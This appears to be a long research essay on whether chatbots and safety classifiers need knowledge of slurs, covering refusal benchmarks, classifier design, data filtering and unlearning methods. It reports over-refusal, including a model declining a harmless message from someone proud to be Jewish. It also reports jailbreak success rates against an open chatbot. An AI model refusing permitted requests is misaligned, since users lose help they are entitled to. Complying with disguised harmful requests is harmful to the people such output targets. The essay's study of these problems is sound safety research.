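Just as a prewritten warning can work, a chatbot can often answer questions about offensive language in general terms. Suppose the pupil with the slur on her locker writes that she is upset and doesn't want to go back to school. A chatbot that doesn't know the word can still tell her that she has done nothing wrong, suggest photographing the locker before anyone cleans it, and help her write to a teacher.

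But it can't tell her what the word means. Replying "It's an offensive term" would only confirm what she had probably guessed. A useful definition explains whom the word insults, how severe it is, and that it can also mean an old garden tool, in case she finds that meaning in a dictionary and can't see why the word is offensive. The meaning also affects the advice, because the school may have a separate procedure for attacks on pupils over where their families come from.

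To translate a slur, a model has to know how strong the words are in both languages. For example, a witness in an asylum case might quote what an attacker shouted at her. If the model translates the slur as "idiot", the translation loses the evidence that the attack was about ethnicity. If it chooses a harsher slur than the original, the witness seems to exaggerate. By contrast, a model that only corrects the spelling in her statement could copy the slur without understanding it.

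History lessons often depend on how ordinary words were used in the past. A student reading a 1930s leaflet that compares Jews to parasites knows what a parasite is. To explain why the comparison was dangerous, a model needs to know how propagandists used it and what people did to Jews afterwards. Filtering every hateful leaflet out of the training data wouldn't necessarily remove that knowledge, since historians have written about the leaflets at length, but a filter that reacts to individual words or phrases might remove the histories too.

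General answers fail worst on coded terms, because a familiar word may not prompt the model to look up a second meaning. If a Black employee asks why a colleague keeps calling him "a Monday", a model without knowledge of the coded meaning might suggest that the colleague thinks he looks tired.

A developer could remove the knowledge from the model and give a glossary of slurs and codes to those who need one, such as moderators and court translators. This is reasonable and gives the developer more control over who has access, but it wouldn't help the employee unless his chatbot had the glossary too.

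### What OpenAI allows its models to say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, forbids hateful content, including slurs, that targets protected groups. It makes an exception for "references or depictions of hateful content from an objective point of view" if the context is critical, analytical or educational and the reply doesn't endorse the content.

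In one example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. The acceptable answer quotes a line from an antisemitic leaflet, clearly labels it as propaganda and explains that it portrays people as vermin. The unacceptable answer gives the same quotation with little more than a date. Because both answers contain the quotation, forbidding it would be the wrong way to enforce the rule.

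The user in that example supplies only one word of the propaganda. To answer, the model has to recall or find a genuine quotation, and a model with no knowledge of such leaflets might invent one. A developer who adopts OpenAI's rule and then removes this knowledge will have a model that can't follow the rule properly. Another company could decide to refuse the request, so the rule doesn't prove that a harmless model must have the knowledge.

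A separate rule lets models translate, paraphrase, summarise or classify text that users supply, even if the models would normally have to decline to produce the result. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk, and that content moderators have legitimate reasons to ask. The model may not add new prohibited material or fill in missing parts. Read literally, this would prevent a model from restoring a slur that a newspaper had masked with asterisks, though the model could presumably still explain whom the slur insults.

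OpenAI revised these rules on 18 August 2026. The summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes about teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of a model's abilities, along with unspecified small edits. It doesn't mention hateful content.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Models sometimes refuse requests that such rules allow. The best-known early test of this is XSTest (2023), by Röttger and colleagues, who also made HateCheck. According to *DART* (2026), XSTest consists of 250 safe prompts containing alarming words, such as "kill" in a harmless context, and it showed that safety-trained models refused many of them because of those words. A later test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced another successor, which has 580 prompts and also records partial refusals.

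*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models on harmless and harmful prompts and used other language models to classify the answers. These are some of its results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
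| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost completely uncorrelated with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Airavata, a model developed for India, refused harmless prompts most often but still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 did well on both measures, so a model can be safe without frequently refusing harmless prompts.

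The figures for harmless ToxiGen prompts, which are all about particular groups, are more relevant than those for OR-Bench, which covers many subjects besides offensive language. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. In one prompt, the writer said they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 8B declined to respond in case its answer seemed discriminatory. On XSTest, Llama 3 8B refused 4.2% of the harmless prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.4%.

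The refusal rate for a question like the pupil's is unknown, because none of these tests covers questions about what slurs mean separately, and all 21 models are older or smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) reports that the models used in that study also sometimes refused to write counterspeech.

A refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute refusals mainly to post-training because models from the same family behave alike across sizes and generations. That reasoning isn't conclusive, since models in a family may also share much of their pretraining data. Bonaldi and colleagues' experiment gives clearer evidence that a model can have knowledge that its answers don't show, because a few sentences of instructions weakened a model's arguments without changing its weights.

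A researcher could test whether a model that refuses to define a slur has learned what the slur means by asking it to choose the right definition from a list of four, or by fitting a linear probe to its activations. If the model passes, adding more abusive text to its training data is unlikely to stop the refusals, and the developer would do better to change the post-training.

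## How safety classifiers are built and whether they can do the recognising alone

A developer could try using two models to avoid choosing between a chatbot that knows about abuse and one trained on little of it. One model, a safety classifier, would be trained on plenty of abusive text and would only label text. The other would be trained on as little abuse as possible and would talk to users. Whether this works depends on how the classifier learns to recognise abuse and how much of what it learns its labels can convey.

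### From language model to classifier

According to Perspective API's closing notice, AI has advanced and there is "now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". The service stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and offers existing users no direct help moving to another system.

Many of the alternative systems that platforms might use began as general language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta made an early one. The researchers took 13,997 opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness. A Llama model wrote a reply to each, cooperating with some requests and refusing others. Meta's own testers then labelled every message and reply as safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into six categories, such as "Violence & Hate". The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version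 of Llama 2 on three quarters of these examples.

Llama Guard takes a written policy as input along with each conversation. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the codes of any categories the text violates. To make the model use the policy rather than memorise the labels, Inan and colleagues deleted categories from the policy at random during training. When they deleted the category that a text violated, they changed the label to "safe". An insult containing a slur therefore counted as safe under a policy that covered only weapons.

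Google's *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) follows the same plan. Gemini, a large model, wrote most of the examples, and three people labelled each one. The researchers also made copies of examples with one group's name swapped for another's, so that the classifier would treat groups alike. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used far more examples and left the policy out of the prompt. Its training data includes harmless requests that look alarming, such as questions about definitions and historical events.

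| Classifier | Starting model | Labelled training examples | Policy in the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 (7B) | About 10,500 | Yes | "Safe" or "unsafe", with categories |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B or 27B) | 10,500, plus copies with group names swapped | Yes | A probability |
| WildGuard | Mistral (7B) | 86,759 | No | Whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal |

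Chance and Chang audited ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier. They found that rewording the policy could steer only the systems that had it in the prompt. They class both WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 as systems that can't be steered. This is surprising for Llama Guard 3, because Inan and colleagues designed the original Llama Guard to accept other people's policies.

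### A score from "Yes" and "No"

ShieldGemma's prompt contains a policy and a text, and asks whether the text violates the policy. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the score uses only two of them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

Suppose the text is the pupil's complaint about being called a slur in class. The model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.45, "No" 0.30, and other words the remaining 0.25. The score is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform removes the complaint. The insult "You are just a [slur] to me" might get 0.72 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No", which gives a score of 0.9.

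A threshold of 0.7 would allow the complaint and still catch the insult. Zeng and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold because they found their classifier could be too strict. But if the post about the family of Mondays at number 12 also scores 0.6, no threshold can remove it and keep the complaint. Changing the threshold makes a classifier more or less strict without improving its ability to tell texts apart.

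(The full formula has two extra settings, one that sharpens or flattens the probabilities and one that pulls every score towards 0.5. They treat "Yes" and "No" alike, so they never move a score across 0.5.)

The prompt also instructs ShieldGemma to answer "Yes" or "No" first and then "walk through step by step", so the reasoning comes too late to improve the verdict. Some newer classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reason through the policy before they answer. This may help with a rule like "allow quotations that report abuse", which requires applying several conditions to one sentence, but reasoning won't supply the meaning of a code that the model has never encountered.

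### Where the knowledge comes from

A classifier could get its knowledge of abuse from pretraining, from the labelled examples or from the policy. An early experiment suggests that pretraining can supply much of it. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) gave language models a text, asked whether it contained, for example, "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", as ShieldGemma does. They did not fine-tune the models for the task and used labelled texts only to choose the threshold.

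The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy across six properties, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model reached 87.3%. When the models were asked about "toxic language" without a definition, the smaller ones again did no better than chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well.

The test was easy because Schick and colleagues used only the texts that Perspective had rated most and least likely to have each property. Their result also complicates the case for keeping toxic text in the training data, because the model that did best, T5, was trained on C4, which T5's makers had filtered with a list of forbidden words. T5 was also much larger than GPT-2 XL, which may explain its advantage, but the filtering hadn't stopped it from learning to recognise abuse.

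Knowledge from pretraining isn't always usable without labelled examples. When Inan and colleagues asked the original Llama 2 to classify texts, it produced no valid labels. Fine-tuning it on labelled examples produced Llama Guard, which could do the task and adapt more easily to other policies. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training examples from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, to perform as well as Llama 2 trained on all of them.

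A classifier's accuracy also depends on which examples it is trained on. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on WildGuard's training data, and its average F1 score on five public tests of harmful requests was 86.0. Llama Guard, built from the same model, scored 74.4. The comparison slightly favours WildGuard's data, because the tests weren't written for Llama Guard's policy. Leaving out 1,888 messages from real chatbot users, about 2% of the training data, lowered WildGuard's score on ToxicChat from 70.8 to 60.5.

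By contrast, the starting model made almost no difference. Rao and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with six models, and the average scores on the same public tests ranged only from 85.9 to 87.0. Llama 2, whose developers had added no filter for toxic text, scored 86.0. OLMo, which was trained on Dolma, a collection that Wang and colleagues describe as rigorously filtered for toxicity, scored 85.9.

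This is probably the best evidence that a good classifier doesn't need a starting model that has read much abuse. Longpre and colleagues found that heavily filtered models did worse at detection even after fine-tuning, but they tested something different. WildGuard's tests mostly measure whether a classifier can tell if someone should get help with a request, and many of the requests are about crime or weapons. A classifier can learn that "write something cruel about my neighbour" is a harmful request without knowing a single slur. Longpre and colleagues used hateful statements, and filtering hurt detection most on sentences that people had written to fool a classifier. Their models were also smaller, and the six models in Rao and colleagues' comparison differ in much more than filtering.

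Gemini generated most of ShieldGemma's labelled examples, and GPT-4 generated some of WildGuard's and checked the labels of many others. A classifier whose starting model was trained on filtered text can therefore still learn about toxic content from a larger model trained on unfiltered text. If every developer filtered out toxic text, people would have to write more of these examples themselves.

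The policy contributes least to a classifier's ability to recognise harmful text. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation data, using a measure that runs up to 1 and is higher when a classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. Llama Guard scored 0.837 under its own policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and a few examples of each category. A policy can specify what to flag, but the policies here refer to "slurs" without listing any, so a classifier could not learn from them that "Monday" can mean a Black person. Unless the code appears among the labelled examples, a classifier that recognises it must have learned it in pretraining.

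Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard's common-sense knowledge is limited by its training and, "importantly, pretraining" data. Zeng and colleagues report that the label ShieldGemma gives a text may still change when one group's name is replaced with another's, and they attribute this largely to biases in the model's pretraining data.

### What developers have said about filtering

Meta chose not to filter Llama 2's training data further, partly so that the model would suit more tasks. Its report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives the example that "it can be better used for hate speech classification". Meta also wanted to avoid accidentally erasing some groups from the data, and expected safety training to need fewer examples. A classifier rated only about 0.2% of the documents as more likely toxic than not.

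Meta reported that Llama 2 was no better than other models at avoiding toxic output before safety training, and suspected that the lack of aggressive filtering was the reason. On one test, the 7-billion-parameter version produced toxic text in 21% of cases, compared with 15% for Falcon, a model of the same size. Meta also did not test the claimed benefit by training a filtered version and comparing how well the two classified hate speech. It relied partly on earlier studies, including the one by Welbl and colleagues.

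Five months later, Meta built Llama Guard on Llama 2, using the model in the way it had described. Meta's policy doesn't seem to have lasted. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 and of a Google model filtered toxic or sexual text out of their pretraining data but didn't publish the exact criteria. The filtering may have been light, because the same paper also cites both models as examples of training on unfiltered or lightly filtered text and suppressing abuse afterwards. Meta built Llama Guard 3 on a model from the Llama 3 family, so it evidently thinks a classifier can work well enough after some filtering.

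How much text a developer can filter out also depends on how much is available. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that anyone training on web pages can discard everything toxic and still have enough left. The paper deals with public-domain text, which is much scarcer, and uses a method that keeps the vast majority of it.

### Whether safety training spoils a chatbot's judgement

A developer who wanted only one model could have the chatbot itself label abuse, provided that safety training hadn't made it worse at this or unwilling to do it. The limited evidence on accuracy is fairly reassuring. In Rao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4, a chatbot with safety training, scored an average of 84.6 on harmful requests and 82.0 on harmful replies, compared with 86.1 and 82.4 for WildGuard. Safety training may still have made GPT-4 less accurate, but outsiders can't check this because they can't test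 a version without it.

Chance and Chang's audit offers similar evidence. They expected fine-tuning for moderation to weaken a model's grasp of context, but their results didn't support this.

Some models refuse to label hateful text. Chance and Chang cite research in which putting a policy in the prompt improved hate speech classification and reduced refusals. *Optimus* (2025) instead uses the refusals of Llama 2's chat version to classify text as toxic, with no labelled examples. This works only if the model has learned to react to toxic text, so it gives some support to the idea that models can still recognise such text after safety training.

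Such a classifier can mislabel harmless messages because chatbots also refuse harmless requests. A classifier based on Llama 3 8B's refusals would have marked as toxic the message from the writer who was proud to be Jewish. Models limited to answering "Yes" or "No" cannot refuse, although they can still give the wrong answer.

### The case for dividing the work

Supporters of using a separate classifier can agree that some system has to recognise abuse and still want to limit how much of it the chatbot learns. Users can't talk a classifier into writing insults if it only returns labels, and if someone tricks the chatbot, it has less abuse to draw on. The developer can also update the classifier when new coded terms appear, without retraining the chatbot, and can use one classifier to protect several products.

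Classifiers can be very effective in this role. Rao and colleagues sent Tulu 2, an open chatbot, 2,000 harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards, and it complied with 79.8% of them. When WildGuard checked both the requests and the replies, the figure fell to 2.4%, while the share of harmless requests that went unanswered rose only from 0% to 0.4%. With Llama Guard 2 in place of WildGuard, compliance was 53.1%. Training Tulu 2 itself to resist such attacks worked about as well as adding WildGuard, lowering compliance to 2.3%. The test probably overstates WildGuard's effectiveness, because its training data included requests disguised by the same method.

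Cleaning the chatbot as well adds further protection, as Welbl and colleagues found when they combined a classifier with strict filtering.

One objection to relying on a classifier alone is that it must be built from a model that knows about abuse. Companies commonly build their classifiers from their own general models, as Meta and Google did, so a company that removed this knowledge from its only general model would have a classifier that started without it too. Pretraining a second model just for classification would be very expensive.

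A developer may not have to train a chatbot on toxic text to build a classifier that recognises it. Wang and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo that had nearly finished pretraining and mixed toxic Reddit posts into the last 4 billion tokens, where they made up about 5% of the text. Linear probes on the model's activations then recognised toxic comments better than before. Each run took at most 36 hours on up to four graphics processors. A developer could therefore train a clean model almost to the end, copy it, and add toxic text only to the copy's remaining training. This late exposure may not teach a model as much as training on abuse throughout pretraining, and a larger model would need more computing power, but the experiment makes giving a classifier this knowledge look like an engineering problem.

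The extra computing resources needed to run two models are also a weak objection for most services. A classifier such as ShieldGemma needs to produce only one word. Its smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.704 on ToxicChat and 0.812 on OpenAI's moderation data, compared with 0.729 and 0.805 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The smallest version needs few resources compared with a very large chatbot. The extra model matters more on a phone, where a 2-billion-parameter classifier would take up more than a quarter as much memory as a 7-billion-parameter chatbot.

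A stronger objection to relying on a classifier alone is that the chatbot still has to understand what people write to it. A good classifier correctly labels the pupil's question about the word on her locker harmless and passes it on, but a chatbot that has never learned the word can't give her a useful answer. The asylum witness and the neighbour who wants to answer the post about number 12 have the same problem.

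The developer could ask the classifier to write an explanation for the chatbot to use, or send questions about slurs to the more knowledgeable model. Either way, the model with the knowledge would write about slurs for users instead of only labelling text, so it would need safety training of its own. This may still be safer than giving the knowledge to a chatbot that handles every request, because the developer could restrict the knowledgeable model to a few tasks. But the original plan, which keeps the knowledge out of the model that writes, works only if the developer accepts poor answers to these questions.

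A chatbot that lacks the knowledge also can't catch the classifier's mistakes. If someone asks for a leaflet on keeping "Mondays" out of the street and the classifier misses the code, a chatbot trained on filtered data might write it in polite language. Filtering makes a model less likely to produce insults, but this leaflet doesn't need insults to do harm. Combining a classifier with a chatbot trained to resist attacks can work better than using either alone. When Rao and colleagues combined WildGuard with the version of Tulu 2 trained this way, only 0.7% of attacks succeeded, although harmless requests went unanswered slightly more often than with either measure alone.

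### Closed services and released weights

The division of labour suits closed services best. The company runs both models on its own computers, so users can't remove the classifier or retrain the chatbot. The objection about cost is weak there, and the one about the starting model has a possible solution, but the problem of understanding users' questions remains. Cleaning the chatbot also improves security less in a closed service than in an open release, because outsiders can attack a closed model only through what they write to it.

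When a developer releases a chatbot's weights, anyone can run it without the classifier. The classifier then protects only the products of those who choose to use it, such as a company building a homework helper. When anyone else runs the chatbot, its own limits are the main protection, which makes the case for removing harmful knowledge from it much stronger.

The developer also has to decide whether to release the classifier. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard all have openly available weights, and all three are language models that can generate text. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may produce unsafe language if someone uses it as a chatbot, and Zeng and colleagues give the same warning about ShieldGemma, because neither model has had safety training for conversation. Someone who wants a model that writes abuse could therefore download the classifier instead of the clean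 chatbot.

Inan and colleagues hired outside testers to look for this kind of misuse and found no risks beyond those of the original Llama 2, which was already available. So releasing Llama Guard probably did little extra harm. The added risk would be greater if the classifier were the developer's only model with detailed knowledge of abuse. Replacing its vocabulary with two possible outputs would make it harder to misuse, though someone with the weights could presumably retrain it to generate text.

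The developer could instead keep the classifier on its own servers and let others send it text. This protects the knowledge, but anyone who runs the clean chatbot then depends on the service staying open. Perspective API worked this way, and the platforms that still use it have to find a replacement.

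## What unlearning removes and what it leaves

Dividing the work between a classifier and a clean chatbot requires a clean chatbot. If the developer's only finished model was trained on a lot of abusive text, the developer must pretrain another or try to make this one unlearn it. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add that the model must perform as well as before on everything unrelated to what it unlearns. It isn't obvious how this applies to slurs, because the developer may want the model to keep recognising insults, which takes knowledge of the toxic text being removed.

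*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing the influence of training data from a model's weights and suppressing certain outputs. It warns that treating them as interchangeable leads to confusion about what unlearning can achieve. Methods for reducing toxicity range from one to the other, and it isn't always clear from a method's name which it does.

### The usual objective

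The developer collects two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain, and trains the model to minimise a combined loss:

$$L = L_F + \alpha L_R$$

The forgetting term $L_F$ is high while the model still handles the first set as it did originally. The retaining term $L_R$ grows as the model's handling of the second set drifts from the original. A larger $\alpha$ protects other abilities better but weakens the forgetting. The right value depends heavily on the model. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026), training adjusted $\alpha$ automatically, and it ended at 0.41 for one model and 78 for another.

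RMU, the method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, applies both terms to the model's activations:

$$L_F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big] \qquad L_R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

$M(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, $u$ is a random direction of length 1 that stays fixed during training, and $c$ is a scaling factor. The first average is over the text to forget and the second is over the text to retain. Training pushes activations on the text to forget towards one meaningless point while holding activations on the text to retain in place.

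Suppose activations had only two numbers. A hateful sentence about people from one region starts at (3, 1), a hateful sentence about another group at (4, −1), and a sentence about rivers at (1, 2). If $u$ is (0, 1) and $c$ is 10, perfect training moves both hateful sentences to (0, 10) and leaves the rivers at (1, 2). Later layers can still easily detect that both hateful sentences came from the forgotten kind of text, because nothing else is near (0, 10), but they can't distinguish which group each one insulted. RMU could in principle destroy detailed knowledge of abuse and leave crude detection intact, much as the filtered medical models could still detect unfamiliar words.

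If the text chosen for the model to retain consists of encyclopedia articles, nothing in the loss trains the model to keep distinguishing "You are just a [slur] to me" from the pupil's complaint about being called one. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) proposes listing only what the model should keep and making it forget everything else, because nobody can list every harmful expression or paraphrase. That could make the model forget codes like "Monday", but it would also remove any knowledge of slurs the developer forgot to list.

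### Why toxicity needed a different objective

Atil and colleagues tested whether an unlearning objective designed for dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, would also reduce toxicity. They used Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The objective lowered toxicity by only 2% to 3%.

The researchers attribute this to differences in how models represent facts and toxicity. Earlier research found that models retrieve facts through fairly regular steps at particular layers and words. Toxicity seems to be more spread out. When the researchers fitted toxicity probes to different layers of Llama 3.1, most pairs of probe directions were more than 60 degrees apart (a cosine below 0.5). An edit aimed at a single direction would therefore miss much of the toxicity in other layers.

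Their replacement uses a separate direction for each layer:

$$L_F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in I} (h_i \cdot w_i)^2\Big]$$

The vector $h_i$ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text in layer $i$, and $w_i$ is the direction of a toxicity probe fitted to that layer of the original model. The set $I$ contained nine layers, three from each of the early, middle and late parts of the network. The loss is zero when every $h_i$ is perpendicular to its $w_i$. On Llama 3.1, edits to one or two layers barely reduced toxicity, while edits to three or more usually worked better.

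The text to forget came from ParaDetox, which pairs rude sentences with polite versions, and the text to retain came from Wikipedia. After training, toxicity on the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts was 6% to 24% lower, depending on the model. To combine toxicity and general knowledge in one score, Atil and colleagues rescale the MMLU result so that guessing counts as zero, then multiply it by 1 minus the toxicity. A model with a toxicity of 0.2 and 70% on MMLU would score 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

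| Model | No unlearning | RMU | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Only Llama 3.1 improved much. The researchers report that the new objective affected Mistral and Llama most, so Mistral's small gain suggests that it lost some general knowledge along with the toxicity.

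The new objective didn't erase toxicity from the activations either. The loss rose in the earlier layers of Llama 3.1 and in some late layers of Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3. In those layers, toxic text became easier to detect with the original probes, even though the models produced less of it.

Even a loss of zero wouldn't make toxic text hard to detect. Suppose the original probe gives harmless texts a value of −2 and toxic texts +2. Unlearning moves the toxic texts to 0, but the retaining term keeps the harmless ones at −2. The old threshold of 0 no longer works, but a new threshold of −1 separates the two kinds of text perfectly.

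### Making toxic text look harmless

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* that linear probes can still find toxic directions in a model's activations after DPO and similar methods. Their method, REPO, trains the model until its activations on toxic and harmless text look alike.

The training data consist of 24,576 openings taken from Wikipedia sentences. Each has a harmless continuation written by GPT-2 and a toxic one written by GPT-2 under the guidance of a toxicity probe. The model reads both. A small classifier called a discriminator then looks at the activation of each token in the last layer and guesses which continuation the token came from. Training improves the discriminator and, at the same time, changes the language model to make the discriminator fail. The language model minimises

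$$\alpha L_R - (1-\alpha) L_D$$

where $L_D$ is the discriminator's loss. The minus sign means that the language model does better when the discriminator does worse. $L_R$ keeps its next-word predictions on the harmless continuations close to those of the original model, which stops it from making everything look alike by producing nonsense.

The researchers tested REPO on the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and on Gemma 2B, an early Google model without safety training. The table gives the average Perspective API score after prompts chosen to provoke abuse, and Gemma's accuracy on MMLU.

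| Method | GPT-2 Medium, toxicity | Gemma 2B, toxicity | Gemma 2B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | 0.486 | 41.8% |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.215 | 42.2% |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 | 42.2% |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.356 | 41.1% |

In the small GPT-2, REPO lowered toxicity from 0.51 to about 0.2 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 28.0 to 28.2. Judged by output alone, REPO is only slightly better than DPO.

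RMU reduced toxicity by more than a quarter here, far more than Atil and colleagues found. The models and settings differ, but part of the reason may be that RMU damaged the output. In the small GPT-2, it raised perplexity on the toxic continuations from 18 to about 2,080, and the model's replies to toxic prompts were largely unintelligible. Unintelligible text gets a low toxicity score because it contains no recognizable insults. If a chatbot trained this way reacted similarly to any text containing a slur, it might also give an unintelligible answer to the pupil who asked about the word on her locker.

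REPO raised the same perplexity only to 70.8. The model typically gave the next token of a toxic continuation about a quarter of its former probability. This is consistent with the model treating an insult as ordinary text and predicting an ordinary next word. In a sample sentence, the activations changed mostly at the toxic words and in the later layers, and hardly at all at neighbouring words. This precision protects the model's handling of harmless text, but it affects the words a moderator needs the model to understand.

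### Preference training left the toxic weights in place

REPO is a response to research on what preference training does inside a model. The early experiment by Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, whose 24 layers each contain a feed-forward block with 4,096 units. A unit has two vectors, a key $k$ and a value $v$. If the current activation is $x$, the unit adds

$$\sigma(k \cdot x)\, v$$

to it. In GPT-2, $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The key thus determines how strongly the unit responds, and the value determines which words become more likely.

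Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest to the direction of their toxicity probe. One promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant", and another promotes "disgrace" and "coward". Subtracting one toxic vector from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so at least some of these vectors affect what the model writes.

DPO left these vectors in place. It made many tiny changes in earlier layers, which added up to a shift in $x$ that kept the toxic units from activating. If $k \cdot x$ falls from 2 to −0.5, for example, the unit's contribution falls from about $1.95v$ to $-0.15v$. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's changes are so small because its loss penalizes large departures from the original model.

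Yang and colleagues found that this explains only a small part of DPO's effect. They measured how every unit's contribution changed in four models. Between 52% and 58% of the units moved away from the toxic direction and the rest towards it, with a net reduction in toxicity. They conclude that the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked".

The layers most involved in toxicity vary between models. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) examined five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and found that these layers came early in TinyLlama and late in Llama 3.2. Editing the feed-forward blocks lowered the share of unsafe outputs by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama 3.2, according to one of the study's two classifiers. Editing only the attention blocks raised the share by 4.6 and 3.6 points.

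Lee and colleagues asked whether a developer could eliminate the toxic regions instead of bypassing them. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, try to do this by finding toxic directions shared across the whole model and deleting them from the feed-forward weights. They report less toxic output and no loss of general capabilities.

REPO changed the weights more than DPO did, especially in later layers, but the keys and values most closely aligned with toxicity still pointed in almost the same direction as before (cosine similarity close to 1). The activations of those units changed much more. So when Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe toxic features as erased, they are describing the activations. The toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues found mostly survive REPO too.

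### When erasure must harm detection

If a method makes the activations on toxic and harmless text identical, no classifier that uses only those activations can tell the two kinds of text apart. Partial erasure also limits how accurate such a classifier can be, and a short derivation gives the exact limit.

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that a toxic text produces activation $a$, and $q(a)$ the probability that a harmless text does. The best classifier chooses whichever is larger, so it makes a mistake with the smaller one. If toxic and harmless texts are equally frequent, its error is

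$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \min\big(p(a), q(a)\big)$$

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Since the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, the values of $\min(p, q)$ add up to $1 - TV$. The lowest possible error is therefore

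$$\text{error} = \frac{1 - TV}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.8, the classifier's error is (1 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.1, or 10%. For example, given 500 toxic and 500 harmless texts, the model might produce activations on 400 of each that never occur with the other kind, while the remaining 100 toxic texts have the same activations as the remaining 100 harmless ones. The classifier has to guess on those 200 and gets about 100 wrong. With a TV of 0, it has to guess on all 1,000, and its error is 50%.

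An average can hide where the damage falls. Perhaps the 200 indistinguishable texts are the ones that contain a slur, half of them insults and half complaints. A classifier could then be right 90% of the time overall and no better than a coin toss on the posts that moderators find hardest. (The formula also assumes equal numbers. If only one text in 100 is toxic, a system that approves everything has an error of just 1%.)

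REPO aims for a TV near 0 in the last layer, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues didn't measure how close it came. Their discriminator was a network with only 16 hidden units, so a stronger classifier might succeed even where it failed. When they used a simpler, linear discriminator, the small GPT-2's toxicity after provoking prompts fell only to 0.24, compared with 0.19 with the usual one. The activations could apparently fool the linear discriminator and still contain information that made abuse more likely.

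### Changing the reply but not the reading

The limit applies to the activations a classifier sees as the model reads a text, not to the words the model writes next. Suppose a model continues hateful comments with more abuse 60% of the time, and training lowers this to 1%. If the activations on the comments still have a TV of 0.8, the best classifier is still wrong on only 10% of them. A harmless model can therefore still detect abuse if training changes how it continues toxic text but not how it reads it.

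DPO may come close to this separation, judging by how little it changes the weights, and Wang and colleagues designed a pretraining method with the same aim. Complete separation may be impossible, because a model reads its own words as it writes and uses the same layers for reading and writing.

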